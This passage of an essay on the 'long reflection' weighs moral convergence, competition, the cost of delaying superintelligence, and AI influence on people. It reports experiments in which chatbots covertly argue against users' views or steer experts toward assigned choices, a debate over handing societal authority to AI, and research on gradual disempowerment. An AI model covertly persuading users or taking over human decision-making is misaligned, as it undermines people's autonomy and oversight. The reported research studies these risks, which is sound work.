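The list lets people with very different ideals work together for a while, which postponement requires. But it doesn't specify how much of one good to give up for another. More technological capability can raise the risk of catastrophe, so people would still disagree about whether to speed up AI. And two groups who both want better arguments to win may disagree about which arguments are better, particularly if one trusts scripture and the other trusts philosophers.

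### Would people who reflect end up agreeing?

People might spend 10,000 years thinking and still not agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would both come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them tells us little about people's final values. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure matters and another thinks what matters is getting what you want. Both would cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, though, the first might want to turn life into a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might consider this a disaster. MacAskill's list for viatopia consists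 largely of goods that are useful for almost any purpose, so it works best before people's final values lead them to want different futures.

The authors also think that people agree partly because they have not yet reflected very much. They compare this to two walkers who set out from the same spot in directions that differ by 5 degrees. The walkers will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. Pressure to conform also keeps people in agreement at present. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

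People whose moral views have diverged might come to agree again by discovering the moral truth, but only if moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse find agreement more likely if realism is correct, but then the truth may be so strange that people don't want to follow it. Many already believe they ought to give more to charity and still don't. If realism is false, people have no common moral truth to find, and each person's conclusions depend on where they started and how they chose to reflect.

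Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. If realism is false, the authors see no reason why people who reflect separately should reach the same answers to all of these questions.

The order in which someone learns things could also change the result. A commenter on Dai's essay asks whether a person who wants to get ethics right should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest. Suppose someone accepts each new principle unless it contradicts one they already hold. If they first accept that nothing can harm a person who doesn't experience it, they will later reject the idea that breaking a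 promise to the dead wrongs them. Someone who learns these in the opposite order may end up with the opposite view. With ten such independent pairs, the same 20 principles could lead to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different moralities without anyone making an error in logic. Real people can revise what they accepted earlier, which would reduce the effect but might not remove it.

The commenter concluded that people should not pursue the result of any reflection too hard. They could begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and see how each one turns out. This approach applies mild optimisation to a civilisation. It would avoid the worst mistakes but never fully achieve anyone's ideal.

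Better advice from AI may not lead people to agree about morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to clear up factual errors and bad reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. But politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may do the same with AI. They may also ignore good advice that seems too alien. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare giving such advice to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

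They are more hopeful about a compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Deals are harder between people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways, such as two groups who want the universe to worship different gods. Threats could also ruin a compromise. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over their resources.

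MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1 percent of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he puts the figure at 5 to 10 percent. A long reflection could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't settle on a single answer, provided it led to a good bargain. But the outcome of a bargain depends on how much power each side has at the time. If a few people controlled the task AI that had made the world safe, they might not need to bargain with anyone.

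### Would competition allow a pause?

Reflection makes no difference if people can't act on its conclusions. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became farmers, though nobody decided that humanity should farm.

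Similarly, if one country spends centuries considering whether to build superintelligence and another builds it, the second may decide the future for both. Competition could also change what people want. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, with those that work hardest gradually replacing the rest. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, these minds might lose consciousness if being conscious didn't help them compete. Even if people later stopped the competition and chose freely, their choice would reflect values that competition had already shaped.

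Assadi identifies three things that could prevent this. A world government could ban harmful practices even when they gave someone an advantage. Strong coordination between countries could do the same without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If all three are absent, he finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future.

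This gives a simple way to estimate a minimum risk. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a world government, a 40 percent chance of strong coordination if there is no such government, and a 30 percent chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.29.$$

These numbers are only illustrative. Assadi's point is that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence. To bring the minimum risk down to 5 percent with three equal chances, each chance would have to be about 63 percent. The true risk could be higher, because a world government might fail to use its power well or might collapse.

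His second condition partly answers Hanson, who thought that only a world government could maintain the pause. Fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya prevented overfishing without an outside authority. They drew lots for numbered places, moved along one place each day, and watched each other. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But a company can train an AI out of sight, whereas the fishers could see when someone took their place. A country might also expect to dominate the world by secretly developing AI, which would give it a stronger reason to cheat than countries had with CFCs.

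AI companies themselves have asked for help with this problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that the companies' executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordination first between companies, then between democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian governments. Amodei admitted that getting China to cooperate would be hard, and he was proposing only a slowdown, a much smaller request than a pause of several centuries.

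### Should people ever hand the decision to AI?

People could also give up the choice voluntarily. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that once an AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They gave the example of self-driving cars, which people should use if statistics show they are safer than human drivers.

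Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February, of life-critical decisions, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

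Leaders of other companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that many people in AI safety expect a handover but only some of them think it would be good.

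Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address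 his previous remarks.

Amodei's distinction is close to the one between a sovereign and a task AI, and it is why the car example is weaker evidence than it seems. People can compare human and computer drivers because they can count deaths and agree that fewer are better. They have no such record for an AI that chooses final values, because they would first have to agree on what counts as a good result. Distributing an economy's resources is harder to classify, since an AI could do it as a task, but deciding whom to reward is a large part of governing.

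A society could also hand over much of its control to AI by delegating only tasks. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then keep all formal decision-making power but rely on AI to tell them their options. Amodei accepts part of this concern and wants people to supervise AI closely when it helps build its successors, because otherwise its abilities could grow faster than anyone can control. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September.

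## Is waiting a neutral choice?

The case for postponing the choice of final values rests on option value, which is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more. Someone new to a city may pay rent for a year before buying a house so that they can find out which neighbourhood suits them. Waiting to choose values looks neutral because it similarly seems to help anyone who is unsure, whatever they end up deciding.

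### What is the option worth?

Suppose people think two theories of value are equally likely to be right, and can design the long-run future for only one of them. The future is worth 100 if they pick the right theory and nothing if they pick the wrong one, so choosing now is worth 50 on average. Suppose also that waiting raises the chance of picking the right theory to 80 percent, but brings a risk $r$ of losing everything in the meantime. Waiting is better if

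$$80(1-r) > 50,$$

which is true as long as $r$ is below 37.5 percent. This limit is generous for a short wait and strict for a long one. Spread evenly over a century, it allows a risk of about 0.5 percent a year. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined, it allows about 1 in 21,000 a year.

People might not have to choose a single theory. A bargain like MacAskill and Moorhouse's division of the galaxies might be worth 60 under either theory. If people can make that bargain now, waiting is better only if it is worth more than 60, instead of 50, and the limit on $r$ falls to 25 percent.

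The result also depends heavily on the 80 percent, which is only a guess. If reflection raised the chance of choosing rightly to 60 percent instead, waiting would be worse than the bargain at any risk above zero. But building a sovereign now would also be dangerous. If the attempt had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting removed that danger, then choosing now without a bargain would be worth only 40, and waiting would be better as long as its own risk was below 50 percent.

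The model leaves out several things that are harder to quantify. It measures both theories on one scale, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may think far more is at stake than someone who cares only about people alive today. It also assumes there is a right theory to find. If there isn't, people who deliberate for 10,000 years may change both their answer and their standard for a good one. Finally, the model ignores everything that happens during the wait and treats the people who will choose as a fixed group whose judgment can only improve.

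### Keeping the future open by closing part of it

A long wait needs institutions that last throughout it and stop anyone from taking over. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. Stocker made a similar objection to the long reflection, and the encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* adds that humanity may therefore be unable to make itself safe first and decide about values afterwards.

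Even modest rules favour some values over others. Guaranteeing free debate overrides the wishes of communities that consider certain ideas blasphemous. A right to leave one's community protects individuals but weakens traditions that depend on people staying. A ban on conquest protects today's borders, including those that earlier conquests created. A ban on redesigning human biology favours people who want humanity to stay roughly as it is.

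One could instead fix a moral baseline and leave the institutions flexible. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests committing in advance not to stray too far from the values of 2026. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over. But the commenter also acknowledges that earlier civilisations with the same idea might have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands.

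A narrower rule would forbid only irreversible steps. It assumes fewer values than a moral baseline, but someone still has to decide which steps count as irreversible. Death is irreversible too, and a rule that delays superintelligence to keep options open may allow deaths that superintelligence could have prevented.

### What does delay cost, and who pays?

In the paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses for as long as it has not settled the surrounding galaxies. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has $10^{13}$ stars, and that advanced technology could use each star's resources to perform $10^{42}$ calculations a second. If simulating one human mind takes $10^{17}$ calculations a second, the supercluster could support

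$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds at a time. A century of delay would then cost about $10^{38}$ lives, or about $10^{29}$ every second. Even if the settlers were all biological, with ten billion around each star, every second of delay would cost more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that avoiding extinction matters far more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This fits Ord's upper limit of millions of years for the reflection. By the same calculation, a reflection of 10,000 years would be worth having if it reduced the probability of a permanent catastrophe by about a thousandth of a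 percentage point, or 1 in 100,000.

That conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, which considers only people who exist or will exist anyway, a future person who is never born loses nothing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this view and considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, then launching it now rather than never lengthens the average life if

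$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97 percent. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Besides building superintelligence now or never, we could wait until AI is safer. When Bostrom includes this option, some delay is often best, but seldom a long one. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the optimal wait is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research halves it each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait is 9.4 years. On this view, spending several centuries on reflection would be a disaster for everyone now alive.

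Even within the person-affecting view, the answer depends on further judgments about value. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research does nothing to reduce it. The tables then recommend:

| Assumption about value | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| All future years count equally | At once |
| Each year counts 3 percent less than the one before | Never |
| The same discount, but life afterwards is twice as good | At once |

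The facts are the same in all three cases, and the reversals come from how the years are valued. With a 3 percent discount, the 40 years that people expect without superintelligence are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years are worth only about 33. A 50 percent risk cuts the 33 to about 16, less than the 18 from waiting. If life afterwards is twice as good, the 16 becomes about 33 and launching is the better choice again.

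A delay would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch serves their interests better than those of people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually favours speed. Bostrom considers and rejects the view that a person of 70 has already had a full life. That view would favour a longer delay, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch.

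The mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58 he is nearer the end of life than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom leaves the effects on future generations to later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. He also warns that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, that an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, and that a pause meant to be brief could become permanent.

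Bostrom accepts that specialised AI might produce treatments for ageing, which would reduce the number of people who die during the wait. In his example, people become confident that within five years medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent. They could then delay superintelligence for 50 years with a lower risk of death than people face over ten years today. With such treatments, the person-affecting view and the view that counts possible people would disagree less about how long to wait. Without them, whoever sets the length of the wait has to choose between the two views, and that choice is one of the questions people were supposed to settle during the wait.

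### Who would take part?

A 10,000-year reflection, with a constant population of 10 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, would involve about 1.25 trillion people. People alive today would make up less than 1 percent of them. Waiting therefore moves most of the power over final values to people not yet born. Many supporters would welcome this, but the first generation would still write the rules, and later generations would grow up under them.

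Future people would also come disproportionately from groups that have many children. If one group's size relative to everyone else's grew by 1 percent a year, it would increase about 145-fold in 500 years. Counting each person equally would then give groups more influence for having large families than for having good arguments.

AI systems would make this problem much worse. If the rules gave each AI a vote, whoever owned the computers could add a million voters by copying one program. If the rules excluded AI systems and some of them turned out to have interests that matter, the reflection would leave out what might be the largest group affected. Organisers could give AI systems a hearing without a vote, but that would still require a provisional judgment about their moral status.

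Animals can't argue for themselves, so people would have to represent them, and would disagree about who should. The length of the reflection also affects animals. Bostrom counts the widespread suffering of humans and animals among the downsides of doing without superintelligence. People could reduce much of that suffering while they reflected, but only if they already believed that it mattered.

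Some people would reject the whole project. A believer who holds that God has revealed the purpose of human life does not regard the question as open. In the option-value calculation, acting on a theory now is worth 100 to someone who is certain of it, and waiting is worth at most 80. Others might object on political grounds, for example because they think a debate about the next million years distracts from poverty and repression today. Both groups could stay out of the debate, but they would still have to obey the rules that protect it.

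A group's willingness to wait could depend as much on its power as on its certainty. A small religious group that expected others to choose for everyone might gladly accept a delay, while a group with a large lead in AI would have more to gain by acting at once. Agreement to wait could therefore be fragile, since a group that supported it while weak might abandon it after gaining power.

### Can limited AI change people's minds?

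The people reflecting on humanity's final values would probably get much of their information and advice from AI, and even a tool AI can influence what they want.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had only chatted about something unrelated to politics:

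| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose conversations contained a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

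In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

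People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into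 a debate.

Two other works support that caution. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world, although every political campaign has access to the technology. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a donation with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated about the same amount in every group. The AI in this experiment was an adviser, whereas Hackenburg's had instructions to raise as much money as it could.

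These results are reassuring about elections, but less so about a long reflection. The point of a reflection is to seek out arguments about values and take them seriously, which is more like the open conversation than the covert one. Dai's example of a friend who passes on a moral argument planted by a hostile AI also involves an open argument, though its source is hidden. The fading of the effects helps only if people stop talking to the AI, and in a reflection they might consult it for life. We also can't infer the effects of decades of advice from eight weeks of covert persuasion on one policy.

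AI can also influence people without trying to win an argument, particularly when several answers are defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable methods the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that method, and the experts did not know its preference had been assigned. They chose the method it favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The coin flip on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which might have been due to chance.

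Afterwards, more than half the experts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Questions about value often have several defensible answers too. Suppose a reflection involved ten such judgments, and a person had an 86 percent chance of following the same AI on each. They would agree with it on all ten about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent if they chose at random. Millions of people using the same model could then reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as evidence that it was right.

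A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks past moral progress came from many people with different blind spots correcting each other. They fear that if society leaves much of its thinking to AI, a few very productive systems with little variety in their output will dominate this process. Several independently built AI advisers would help, as long as their developers had not trained them on much the same material.

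### Losing influence without a takeover

Limited AI could also change who has influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and about 60 percent of national income in the United States has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and cooperative officials. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people, and those that kept people involved would lose to those that did not.

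The process would spread from one part of society to another. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion, making it harder for citizens to protect their jobs through politics. People might stay rich in absolute terms while a shrinking share of the economy went toward what they wanted.

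Culture matters most for the choice of final values. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what a society produces could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data. Other companies' models could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, although nobody had planned this and it did little harm.

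This scenario is a problem for postponement because every AI in it could be an obedient task AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make individual systems follow their designers' intentions, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence. People could keep the formal right to choose humanity's final values but have little power left to carry out the choice.

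The argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and finds that both assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption would not hold if AI were really paused, though companies could still replace many workers with existing systems. It's also unclear that people need to be economically useful to keep their influence. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments work hard to please them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensions still depend on other people's work, and that no government has ever been able to do without human workers.

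People's risk of losing influence while they waited would depend on the kind of limited AI they used. Ord's narrow tools, such as theorem provers, would leave most jobs and nearly all public debate to people. Millions of general task AIs could help much more, including with medical research that would reduce the harm done by waiting, but they would also replace far more of the work that gives people influence.
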